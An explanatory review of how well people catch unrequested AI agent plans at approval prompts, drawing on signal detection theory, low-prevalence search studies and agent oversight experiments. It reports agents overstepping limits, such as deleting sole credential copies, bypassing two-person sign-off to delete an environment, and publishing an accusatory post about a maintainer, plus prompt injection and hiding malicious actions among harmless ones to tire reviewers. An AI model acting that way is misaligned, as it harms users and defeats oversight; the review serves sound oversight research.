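# How well people catch agent plans they never requested, and which approval prompts help

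## What an unrequested agent plan is and how approval works

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf, such as writing and running code, sending email, filling in forms or buying things. Many agents stop at certain points and ask the person to approve the next step, which is sometimes something the person never asked for. OpenAI gave a harmless example in September 2026, when it launched its always-on personal agents, called Dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes the demonstration, in which a Dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two food deliveries with prices. After the user picks one, the Dot shows the order details and waits for approval before placing the order.

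This user had requested nothing but probably wanted the food. An unrequested action is one that the user didn't ask for and that isn't needed to carry out their request. It can be welcome, pointless or disastrous. How well people catch the bad ones depends partly on what the agent shows them and when.

### Agents, tool calls and approval prompts

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function ("send email", "delete file") and gives details such as an address or a file name. A surrounding program runs the call and passes the result back to the model, which writes the next call. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, define an agent as an AI system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts toward goals the user has specified. An agent that offers dinner to someone who hasn't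 specified a goal barely fits the last part of that definition.

With an approval prompt, the surrounding program holds the call, shows the person a screen, and executes the call only if the person allows it. Companies choose which calls to hold. OpenAI promises in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that the agent will request permission before "actions of consequence". In *Introducing Muse*, the September 2026 press release for a rival to Dots, Meta gives sending an email and making a purchase as examples of actions that need approval. Reading is usually less restricted. A Dot's background research runs on read-only tools, so the agent can read much of someone's connected accounts before anything needs approval. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) surveyed 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found approval prompts of this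 kind in 15.

Under action approval, the person decides on one held call at a time. In an example from Wang, Li and Tian, asking a coding agent to refactor an authentication module can set off dozens of prompts, one for each file write, shell command and call to an outside service. People tend to respond less and less to a prompt that keeps coming back without consequence, which is called habituation. Under plan approval, the agent first lists the steps it intends to take, and the person accepts or rejects the list before any step runs.

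Users can miss different things under plan approval and action approval. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a user asks an agent, in casual language, to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth, .env.old, is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Under plan approval, the user might read "remove leftover files", which sounds like what they asked for. Under action approval, they would see a command that deletes .env.old by name, though perhaps as the third of several similar deletions, while they were busy with something else.

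An agent has to replan as new sub-goals come up and outside conditions change, so it may end up following a different plan from the one someone approved. For this reason, Wang and colleagues reject permission given once, at the start, as a complete solution.

### Where unrequested plans come from

Qu, Zhang and colleagues ran four coding agents on the untidy folder, and three of them deleted the credentials. The request was ordinary, and nobody had attacked the agents. This is overreach, in which an agent adds an unrequested action on its own while doing a task the user assigned.

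How often agents overreach varies widely. Over about 7,500 runs on 500 scenarios, Qu and colleagues recorded overreach in 5.4 to 27.7% of runs for three products with permissive defaults (Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI), depending on the product and the model inside it. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overreached in 0.2 to 4.5% of runs. On a paired set of scenarios, Claude Code never overreached when the prompt contained a block spelling out what the user consented to, which people seldom write. When only that block was removed, it overreached in 17.1% of the scenarios.

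A follow-up by the same researchers, *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), makes it harder to attribute OpenHands' low rates in the earlier study to asking. In *SNARE*, OpenHands running the model GLM-5 had the highest overreach rate of all twenty combinations of agent and model, 57.2%, against 19.51% across all 10,000 runs. These rates are high by design and don't show how often agents overreach in ordinary use, because the method steers its runs toward the scenarios that most often trigger overreach and adds small nudges to the prompts and files. The earlier study ran with permission gates switched off, so its rates describe what agents attempt, and therefore what a reviewer would have had to catch.

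In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page, email or file. The model receives both this material and the user's request as text, and it may follow the planted instruction. If it does, the user sees their own agent propose, in the usual window, something the attacker wanted. Users sometimes make this easier through requests such as "read the file and follow its instructions", which Wang and colleagues point to in their survey of production systems. Such requests authorize whatever the file contains.

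Another person or program can also openly set an agent to work. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's launch post for Dots, which describes Dots inside the company that start investigating as soon as a bug appears in Slack, the workplace chat service. The person who posts the bug need not address an agent. Attackers can do this too. In one incident that Wang, Zhu and colleagues collected, an attacker got into a trading agent's dashboard and induced the agent to move funds, and nobody saw the queued instructions until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet. At a financial services firm, a request phrased as routine administration led an agent to export 45,000 customer records without an approval prompt.

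The remaining source of unrequested plans is agents that companies build to propose work unasked. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers of its $20-a-month plan on December 2, 2026; individual users had previously needed the $100 plan. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. The launch post advertises finished work that arrives "sometimes before you even think to ask". Reynar relays the post's story of an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication: the Dot found the omission, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved. Meta likewise promises that Muse will make suggestions "unprompted", keep working after the user closes the app, and come back when it needs approval.

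When an agent only responds to requests, an unrequested plan is a sign that something has gone wrong, which is reason enough to refuse it. That no longer holds with a Dot or a Muse, because making unrequested proposals is much of what the product is for. If a hostile email contains a fake bill and steers the agent into proposing to pay it, the resulting prompt could look a lot like the one the tester was right to approve. The user has to judge the content of the proposal, including whether the debt is real and whether the account number is the right one. That check is slower and harder than noticing that the plan was unrequested, and the user has to make it after being interrupted by the prompt.

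### Unrequested, unwanted and harmful

Studies often merge these properties, but an action can easily have one without the others. The forgotten invoice was unrequested but welcome. Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe a journalist who asked Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs in the neighborhood. It bought a dozen for about $31 on the journalist's card, which was unrequested and unwanted but did little damage. Losing the only copy of a live system's credentials is plainly harmful. A request can also be harmful itself, if the user names the wrong folder. The approval prompt then matches the request exactly, so a reviewer who only compares the two will approve the action.

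Published definitions divide these cases differently. Qu and colleagues call an action "overeager" if the prompt does not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something in the environment (files, processes, network connections) or reads from a listed sensitive location. The definition does not depend on harm or on the user's wishes. The scoring in *SNARE* flags any unsolicited new file, including one the user might have been glad to have.

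Wang, Zhu and colleagues built their taxonomy of human-agent interaction failures from 695 publicly documented incidents. They included only events with negative consequences, so the taxonomy leaves out welcome surprises. The most common of their twelve failure modes, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated in the current task. In 170 of these, the user was involved in each contribution the agent made, as when a student asked an image tool for a more professional headshot and got one with lighter skin and blue eyes. In the other 91, the agent took the lead. For example, after a volunteer maintainer rejected a coding agent's contribution to a software project, the agent looked him up and published a post accusing him of discrimination. The counts reflect what the press and the public reported, and Wang, Zhu and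 colleagues do not treat them as a measure of how often such failures happen.

The boundaries that researchers annotate in advance will not always match the user's own. In one *SNARE* scenario, the user asks the agent to migrate a database and reuse the existing configuration. The agent opens a configuration file and copies the live password into a script. Qu and colleagues count opening the file as out of scope, but some developers would object only to the copying. In their survey, Wang and colleagues illustrate the general problem with the request "fix this bug", which has too little detail for any later check to settle borderline cases. Any figure for unrequested actions is therefore somewhat noisy, especially where requests are short.

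The incident taxonomy has a separate category, with 44 cases, for authority that outlives its purpose. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix in December 2025. It used that access to bypass the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems, then deleted and recreated an environment, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use the case to show that an approval step can fail in several ways. The agent may skip the step, the agent may inherit the authority of the person the step was meant to protect, the step may be missing for the one operation that matters, or reviewers may come to approve requests without really checking them. The reviewer is at fault only in the last case. In the others, nobody gets a real chance to refuse, so better prompts would not have helped.

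### Two older approval screens

People were approving requests from software long before agents existed, and two kinds of screen come closest to an agent's prompt.

A push login adds a second check to a password. After someone enters a user name and password on a website, the service sends a notification to the account holder's registered phone asking whether the holder is trying to sign in. Tapping Approve opens the session. The service has no way to identify who typed the password, so if a thief has it, the holder gets the same notification for a login they never started. The thief can also trigger repeated notifications, hoping the holder accepts one (push bombing). Push login closely resembles action approval because each prompt covers a single event, offers two buttons and little detail, and follows many earlier prompts that the holder triggered.

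An OAuth consent screen appears when an application requests permission to read from or act on a person's account with another service. Say someone clicks "connect my calendar" in a scheduling app. The app sends the browser to the calendar's provider with a list of the permissions it requests, called scopes. The provider shows a page with the app's name and those permissions. If the person clicks Allow, the app receives a token, a string of characters that lets it use the permissions without the password until the token expires or someone revokes it. The app may request more than its job needs, which corresponds to overreach in an agent plan, and an attacker can send a link that leads to a genuine consent page for a hostile app. The screen resembles plan approval more than action approval because one click covers many later actions that the person will not see individually.

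Neither parallel is exact. An account holder can judge a push login prompt from memory, because a legitimate one matches something they did seconds ago, but an agent's tool call may be a proper step that the user has never heard of.

### Catch rate, false refusal rate and prevalence

To measure how well someone reviews requests, researchers must first decide which requests a good reviewer would refuse. For an agent like a Dot, these bad requests can't include every unrequested proposal, because then approving the invoice would count as a mistake. Prevalence is the share of bad requests among all requests shown. The catch rate is the share of bad requests that the reviewer refuses, and the false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the reviewer refuses.

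The table gives invented counts for three reviewers who each see the same 1,000 requests, 20 of them bad, a prevalence of 2%.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 20) | Legitimate requests refused (of 980) | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads each request | 16 | 49 | 80% | 5% |
| Refuses four in five at random | 16 | 784 | 80% | 80% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

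The first two reviewers have the same catch rate, even though one of them does not read the requests. A study that shows people only bad requests, or reports only how many of those they refused, cannot distinguish between these two reviewers. It also cannot show whether a new warning helped people see the problem or just made them nervous about everything. Measuring overall accuracy does not solve this, because the reviewer who approves everything is right 980 times in 1,000, while the one who reads is right 947 times.

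The share of refusals that are correct depends on prevalence, the proportion of requests that are bad. The careful reader refuses 65 requests, 49 of them legitimate, so about three in four refusals are wrong. If an experimenter makes half the requests bad, perhaps to get enough data from a short session, the same catch rate and false refusal rate give 400 correct refusals and 25 wrong ones. In general, with prevalence p, catch rate c and false refusal rate f, the share of refusals that are correct is pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). This comparison assumes that c and f stay the same as p falls, but real reviewers' rates may change.

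## Theory and models of why people miss rare bad requests

Users can catch an unrequested plan by comparing it with what they asked for, even if they don't understand the command on the screen, but they have to remember their request accurately. This is harder during long agent tasks, which Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) note in *When Should Users Check?* often run to 30 steps and 10 to 30 minutes. By the time a prompt appears, the user may remember the goal but not the limits they set. Someone running several agents also has to work out which task the prompt belongs to, and may mistake an action that belongs to none of them for part of another job. Computers constantly do things nobody requested, such as installing updates and syncing files, so a user who doesn't recognize a prompt may attribute it to a background process.

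An unrequested action can also look like a sensible part of the job. Zhou and colleagues had eight people supervise agents on five tasks each and say aloud how they judged the results. In five of the 40 trials, the participant failed to identify an error. Two were hotel bookings, where it was unclear whether some of the agent's choices were errors, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport. The other three were in a cooking game. The participants saw that something had gone wrong but missed the first bad step, because the agent carried on and they expected it to correct itself.

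People looking for one thing can miss another in plain sight. Wolfe (2022) recounts an experiment in which Simons and Chabris asked viewers to count the passes in a ball game. About half failed to report a person in a gorilla suit who walked into the middle of the game. Experts do this too. Jeremy Wolfe's review *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes an experiment in which radiologists searched chest scans for small white nodules. Only four of the 24 reported a gorilla that the experimenters had added to the scans. Similarly, a developer who checks approval prompts for commands that might break the build could overlook an unfamiliar email address.

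### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates two reasons for missing a bad request: the reviewer can't tell it from a legitimate one, or the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before refusing anything. Suppose each request arouses some amount of suspicion. Bad requests arouse more on average, but the two bell curves overlap. The distance between their centers, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

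d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For approval prompts, the hit rate is the catch rate and the false alarm rate is the false refusal rate. The criterion is how suspicious a reviewer must be before refusing. It is calculated as c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)], where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher c means the reviewer is more reluctant to refuse.

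Of the three reviewers compared earlier, the careful one caught 80% of bad requests and refused 5% of legitimate ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. The one who refused at random has a d′ of zero. If the careful reviewer becomes more reluctant to refuse but can still tell good requests from bad equally well, their catch rate falls to 56% when they refuse 1% of legitimate requests, and to 27% when they refuse 0.1%.

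A reviewer can have good reason to move the criterion this way. To minimize expected cost, they should refuse only when the evidence favors "bad" over "legitimate" by a ratio of at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false refusal / cost of a miss),

where p is the prevalence. If the two mistakes cost the same, a reviewer with a d′ of 2.5 should catch 89% of bad requests when half of all requests are bad, but only 37% when 2% are. They would have to regard a miss as 49 times as costly as a false refusal to get back to 89%. A low catch rate at low prevalence is therefore no proof of carelessness, though it may mean that the reviewer has underestimated what a miss would cost.

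### Search experiments with rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, somewhat like those at airport security, for a target that was sometimes there. Observers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar experiment with 20 young adults, who looked for tools among toys, birds, clothes and fruit over 1,400 trials. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The table gives the participants' error rates. The d′ and c values are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages.

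| Images with a target | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c | Misses in the group that could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 | 10% |

Sensitivity barely moved. Misses tripled because people became less willing to answer "present".

The last column suggests why. People in that group missed 27% of the rarest targets before their corrections were counted, and 10% after. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that observers had often noticed the tool but had already pressed "absent", the answer they had been giving for minutes. If approval works the same way, a short delay before the action runs would let users take back some bad approvals. Taking back the click later wouldn't always help, since a user can't recall a sent email or restore a deleted file that had no other copy.

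Hasty key presses can't be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears in radiology, where readers spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. Fleck and Mitroff had doubted that it would, citing a 2003 study that found no effect, but Wolfe's review describes later work by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe that did find one. Radiologists read 100 breast-screening cases, half with cancer, as a single set. The researchers also slipped the same cases into the hospital's normal workflow, where cancer is rare, over many months. There, the miss rate more than doubled, to about 30%, while false alarms fell somewhat.

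*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the same pattern. When targets were rare, the criterion shifted toward "absent" by 1.80 standard deviations, a very large effect, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because less precise studies reported larger shifts, a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with enough data to include.

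Searches are hard because people must find the target, whereas an approval prompt for a single action shows the user one item to classify, and this difference could matter. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which rarity had the opposite effect when people got no feedback. They broadened the rare category and began to put more borderline cases in it. With feedback they became more conservative, as in visual search. In the pooled search studies, feedback after every trial was also associated with a larger shift toward answering "absent". Users seldom find out whether an approval was right, so the laboratory figures may overstate how far their criterion moves. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still saw misses triple, so the effect doesn't require it.

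Some kinds of bad request can also be much rarer than bad requests overall. In the game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, a user who has learned to watch for file deletions may never have seen an agent ask to forward a mailbox, and so may miss that request.

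Fleck and Mitroff warned people that targets would be rare and told them to resist answering "absent" automatically, but this didn't remove the problem. Wolfe's group tried seven changes to the task, including having two people search together and forcing slower responses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of the seven, adding bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, increased detection of rare targets. That change also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it shifted the criterion without changing sensitivity. Lapses of attention may also cause misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people searching for targets present on 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to drifting attention.

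### Complacency and rational neglect

So far we have considered a reviewer with nothing else to do, but people who delegate a task to an agent usually do so to work on another. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed decades of research on people who supervise machines. They found that automation complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely than they should, occurs when other tasks compete for their attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it. They also describe automation bias, in which people who rely on an imperfect decision aid miss problems it failed to flag or act on its bad advice. Training and instructions don't prevent that either. A user who approves a bad step because the agent proposed it is acting on bad advice in this way.

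Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that people can be right to ignore security advice, even though doing so looks like complacency. Everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it every day, but it benefits only the few who would otherwise have become victims. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. Averaged over all users and all days, the loss is 0.98 seconds per person per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

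Herley applied this to the warnings browsers show when they can't verify a website's certificate. He found no evidence that such a warning had saved anyone from harm. Legitimate sites with expired or misconfigured certificates triggered nearly all of them, so users who clicked through were judging the risk correctly. For phishing, he estimated yearly US losses at $60 million, or 33 cents for each person online. At the minimum wage, 33 cents pays for 2.6 minutes a year of reading web addresses. Banks also refunded most victims, so users had even less to gain from checking.

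The same calculation applies to approval prompts. Reading a prompt is worthwhile if the time it takes is less than the prevalence of bad prompts, times the improvement in catch rate from reading, times the harm avoided, measured in time. Suppose reading takes five seconds, 1% of prompts are bad, and reading raises the chance of catching a bad one by 50 percentage points. Reading is then worthwhile if the average bad action takes more than about 17 minutes to fix. If only one prompt in 1,000 is bad, the threshold is nearly three hours. By this standard, a developer whose agent works in a disposable copy of a project can reasonably approve everything.

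Herley's calculation counts the users whom a warning saved but leaves out the attacks it deterred. He observes that phishing sites almost never use certificates, because attackers would rather go without one than risk setting off the warning, and he doesn't suggest abolishing certificates. His figures are also averages over millions of people whose losses were mostly small or refunded, whereas no bank will reimburse a user whose agent deletes a database. Finally, the calculation assumes that users know roughly how common bad requests are and how much harm they do. Someone new to an agent knows neither, and someone who has stopped reading prompts is no longer learning about either.

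Harm also varies widely from one prompt to the next. Users would like to read only the dangerous prompts, but they can't tell which those are without reading them all. Software that sorts actions by potential harm before asking for approval could make reading worthwhile again by showing people fewer prompts with more at stake in each.

### When asking more makes review worse

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) modeled that sorting problem. A guard, made of fixed rules plus a language model, gives each proposed action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions scoring below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a person. Turan tested the guard on 125 coding-agent actions, deliberately weighted toward hard cases. He had hand-labeled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as needing to be blocked.

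Turan set the penalty for letting through an action that should be blocked at 50 times the penalty for a needless prompt. Assuming the human reviewer never errs, the policy with the lowest penalty was to send nearly everything to the reviewer.

He then let the reviewer tire. After ℓ reviews, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews. By the 45th they catch 60% of dangerous actions, and from the 65th onward they catch 20%. A dangerous action can now get through in two ways: the guard never sends it, or the guard sends it to someone too tired to catch it. Turan moved the threshold and added up both.

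| Reviewer's capacity | Share of actions sent at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through at the best threshold | Dangerous actions let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The formula shows why the best share is below 100%. Suppose 20 dangerous actions are still to come while the reviewer is tiring. If reviewing one more action first lowers the chance of catching each by 0.02, the reviewer will catch 0.4 fewer of them on average. The extra review is worthwhile only if the added action is quite likely to be dangerous. The actions with the lowest scores usually aren't, so past some point each additional prompt reduces the total number of dangerous actions caught.

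This result depends on the guard's scores being at least somewhat informative. If they were random, sending every action to the reviewer would be best, because even a tired reviewer who catches 20% of dangerous actions is better than no reviewer. The peak also depends on the shape of the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and didn't fit to data from people, although experiments have measured a fall in catch rate over a session of approvals. In the model, fatigue depends only on the number of reviews, so breaks don't help and 60 alarming prompts are as tiring as 60 dull ones. The model also leaves out the effects of rarity, because two-thirds of Turan's actions needed approval or blocking. He presents the peak as a consequence of his assumptions, and the absolute percentages mean little outside this deliberately difficult set of actions.

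An attacker can exploit the same fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, with a capacity of 25, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that sent 26% kept the success rate at zero until the attacker had added about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, the attack succeeded around 80% of the time, which was also its highest success rate against the stricter guard.

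### Choosing checkpoints to save time

Zhou and colleagues also studied how often an agent should ask, but their model, presented at the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, assumes that the user is reliable and the agent makes mistakes. The aim is to finish a task correctly in the least time. If the user checks only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and the user has to search the whole history to find it. If the user checks every step, the agent saves them little or no time.

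Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check at step j. The expected time to finish is

T(i, j) = confirm(j) + P(no error by j) × T\*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose(i+1 to m) + correct(m) + redo(m to j) + T\*(m − 1)].

T\* is the expected time from a given step if all later checks are well placed. The sum covers every step m where the first error could occur. The program works backward from the last step and picks the best next check for each starting point. In one five-step example, the agent's chance of getting each step right was 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%. A user who had verified step 1 would then check at steps 2, 3 and 5.

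Forty-eight people tried the schedule on simulated shopping, image-editing and cooking tasks. They finished in 229 seconds on average, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors, where the schedule saved about 29% of the time. When errors came late, tasks took 4.5% longer with the schedule. Each check was also 38% quicker, since users had only the latest steps to consider.

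The model has a serious limitation as a guide to catching unrequested actions because it assumes the agent can fix any mistake by redoing steps. Users check steps only after they have run, so the model would count a deleted file as a delay of a few seconds. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding money and risk to the costs, along with mandatory checks before high-stakes actions. The model also assumes that users who check will see the error, but participants in the preliminary study sometimes missed it. Six of the seven trials each participant completed contained an error, so the experiment can't show how well people check when errors are rare. A more accurate agent would make errors harder to catch, because the schedule would call for fewer checks and most of them would turn up nothing.

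### An illustrative day of 200 prompts

All the numbers in this example are invented. An agent shows its user 200 prompts in a day, and two of them, at random positions, are for harmful actions the user never requested. The user has a 90% chance of catching a bad request on the first prompt. That chance shrinks by 1% of its current value with each further prompt, to 55% by the 50th and 12% by the 200th. The average catch rate over the day is 39%.

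In a second version of the day, software selects 20 actions for the user to review and lets the other 180 run without asking. The user tires at the same rate per prompt but sees only 20 prompts, with an average catch rate of 82%. The table compares a selection that always includes both bad actions with a random selection.

| Policy | Bad actions caught, on average (of 2) | Chance of catching both |
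|---|---|---|
| All 200 prompts | 0.78 | 15% |
| 20 prompts that include both bad actions | 1.64 | 67% |
| 20 prompts chosen at random | 0.16 | Under 1% |

Showing fewer prompts helps only if the software selects enough of the bad actions. In this example, each bad action needs at least a 48% chance of being among the 20 for the shorter list to match the full one. This figure ignores the rise in the prevalence of bad actions from 1% to as much as 10%, which might make the user more willing to refuse. The threshold is very sensitive to how fast the user tires. If the catch rate shrank by only 0.1% per prompt, the user would still catch 82% of bad actions over 200 prompts, and the software would have to select about 92% of them for the shorter list to do as well.

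## Experiments in which people approve or refuse single agent actions

Turan assumed a fatigue curve for his reviewer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic's announcement about its own coding agent, includes measurements from people.

### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, away from their own code and real projects. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of its original text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know which behavior was being measured.

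They refused the command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks actions in a person's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and subtraction gives the remaining figures in the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
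| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

In this study, the testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the software let through, about 5%, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. Requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the testers were good at spotting what the software missed.

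The catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. The reviewer's catch rate in Turan's model also declines, but it starts at 100% and never drops below 20%, so Anthropic's testers did worse from the start than the model's reviewer ever does. Fatigue can explain only part of the result, since even fresh testers approved about five in six dangerous commands.

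Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. The slope may therefore partly reflect differences between testers or their tasks. Someone who has answered 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start, or may have had a task that triggered more prompts. Placing the command at random in sessions of similar length would address this problem, but Anthropic doesn't say how the study chose when to show the command.

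### How far the 13.6% figure carries

The testers had little to lose, so by Herley's reasoning they had little cause to read, and some may have guessed, correctly, that the study wouldn't let them do real harm. A developer with live credentials on the same machine has more reason to read. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual, in which case 13.6% would make people look more careful than they usually are. The published figures don't show which effect was larger.

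"Clearly dangerous" is also hard to interpret, because the article gives no examples of the commands, and how clear the danger was would depend on the tester's experience with a command line. The article's text calls the participants "paid professional testers", while a chart caption calls them "paid developers". The software developer Simon Willison quoted that caption in a short blog post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). He accepted that automated review works better than constant human approval, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of the article's separate claims about prompt injection. The approval experiment would also benefit from independent confirmation, since Anthropic published it to justify making its own automated reviewer the default.

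A bigger gap is that Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for the testers. If they refused 1% of ordinary prompts, a catch rate of 13.6% implies a d′ of about 1.2, so they had some ability to tell the dangerous command apart. If they refused 10%, d′ is about 0.2 and they were close to guessing. The fall in catch rate over a session is ambiguous for the same reason. If false refusals dropped from 2% to 0.3%, the catch rate could have fallen from 17% to 5% because testers became more reluctant to refuse anything, with no change in how well they recognized danger.

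The missing human false refusal rate matters less when comparing people with software. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a false refusal rate of 0.4% that Anthropic reported for its automated reviewer in real use. A person who never refused a legitimate action would improve on that by only 0.4 percentage points, which would not make up for missing most of the dangerous commands. This argument is rough because the 0.4% comes from different sessions, but the human rate is very unlikely to change the ranking.

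The experiment doesn't show how people treat an unrequested action that doesn't look dangerous. The planted commands were presumably both unrequested and dangerous-looking, so a tester who refused one could have been reacting to either property. Evidence from software suggests that an action can be unrequested without looking dangerous. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 50 working sessions from six developers, with 1,435 tool calls, and marked 291 calls that went beyond what the developer had already authorized. When they replayed the sessions through Anthropic's automated reviewer, it stopped six of the 291. In one session, an agent working in one project's folder later deleted a folder belonging to another project. The reviewer allowed this because it classified deleting local files as routine.

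The 2% result shows that a reviewer can be good at stopping dangerous commands while hardly noticing a change of scope. It isn't a catch rate for unrequested actions, because Li and colleagues marked calls that crossed the limits of earlier permissions, and the developers' tasks may well have needed some of those calls. People might also miss changes of scope, or they might notice them better than software does, since they know what they meant to ask for.

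### Seven unrequested actions in a simulated day

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, directly tested how people respond to agent actions they had not requested. In the study, 113 US residents who worked outside the software industry supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day that covered morning email and calendar tasks, the airport, and an evening of tidying up the trip plans. The day's stated goals required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass. Each prompt described its action in plain language, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

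One group of participants allowed or denied each action. For a second group, a model had screened the actions in advance. It ran eight automatically and passed ten to the participants, including all seven overreach actions. A third group wrote rules before the day began, telling the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and always ran.

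| | Every action | Screened by a model | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach as a share of prompts | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

In Yan's experiment, people who decided on every action completed 94.1% of the 11 required actions, a false refusal rate of 5.9%. Together with the catch rate of 59.6%, that gives a d′ of about 1.8. These participants could tell required actions from overreach reasonably well, at least by Yan's definition.

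With screening, participants completed more of the required actions (96.9%), but eight of the 11 ran without a prompt. Participants were asked to approve only the other three, which were booking a $35 ride, moving a promotional email to the trash and deleting a duplicate itinerary. They refused about one in nine of these prompts.

The screening model removed eight unnecessary prompts and passed every unrequested action to a person, so blocking those actions still depended on people refusing them. People blocked slightly less than when they saw every prompt, though the difference was small enough to be chance in groups of this size. Screening can help by sparing a tired reviewer, but these participants spent about two minutes on the prompts and had little time to get tired.

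### Why helpful overreach gets approved

Approval rates varied widely among the seven actions, which the averages don't show. This table gives the share of prompts that participants approved for each action. Everyone in the first two groups saw all seven, while people with their own rules saw an action only if their rule for its category was "ask".

| Unrequested action | Every action | Screened by a model | Own rules |
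|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
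| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

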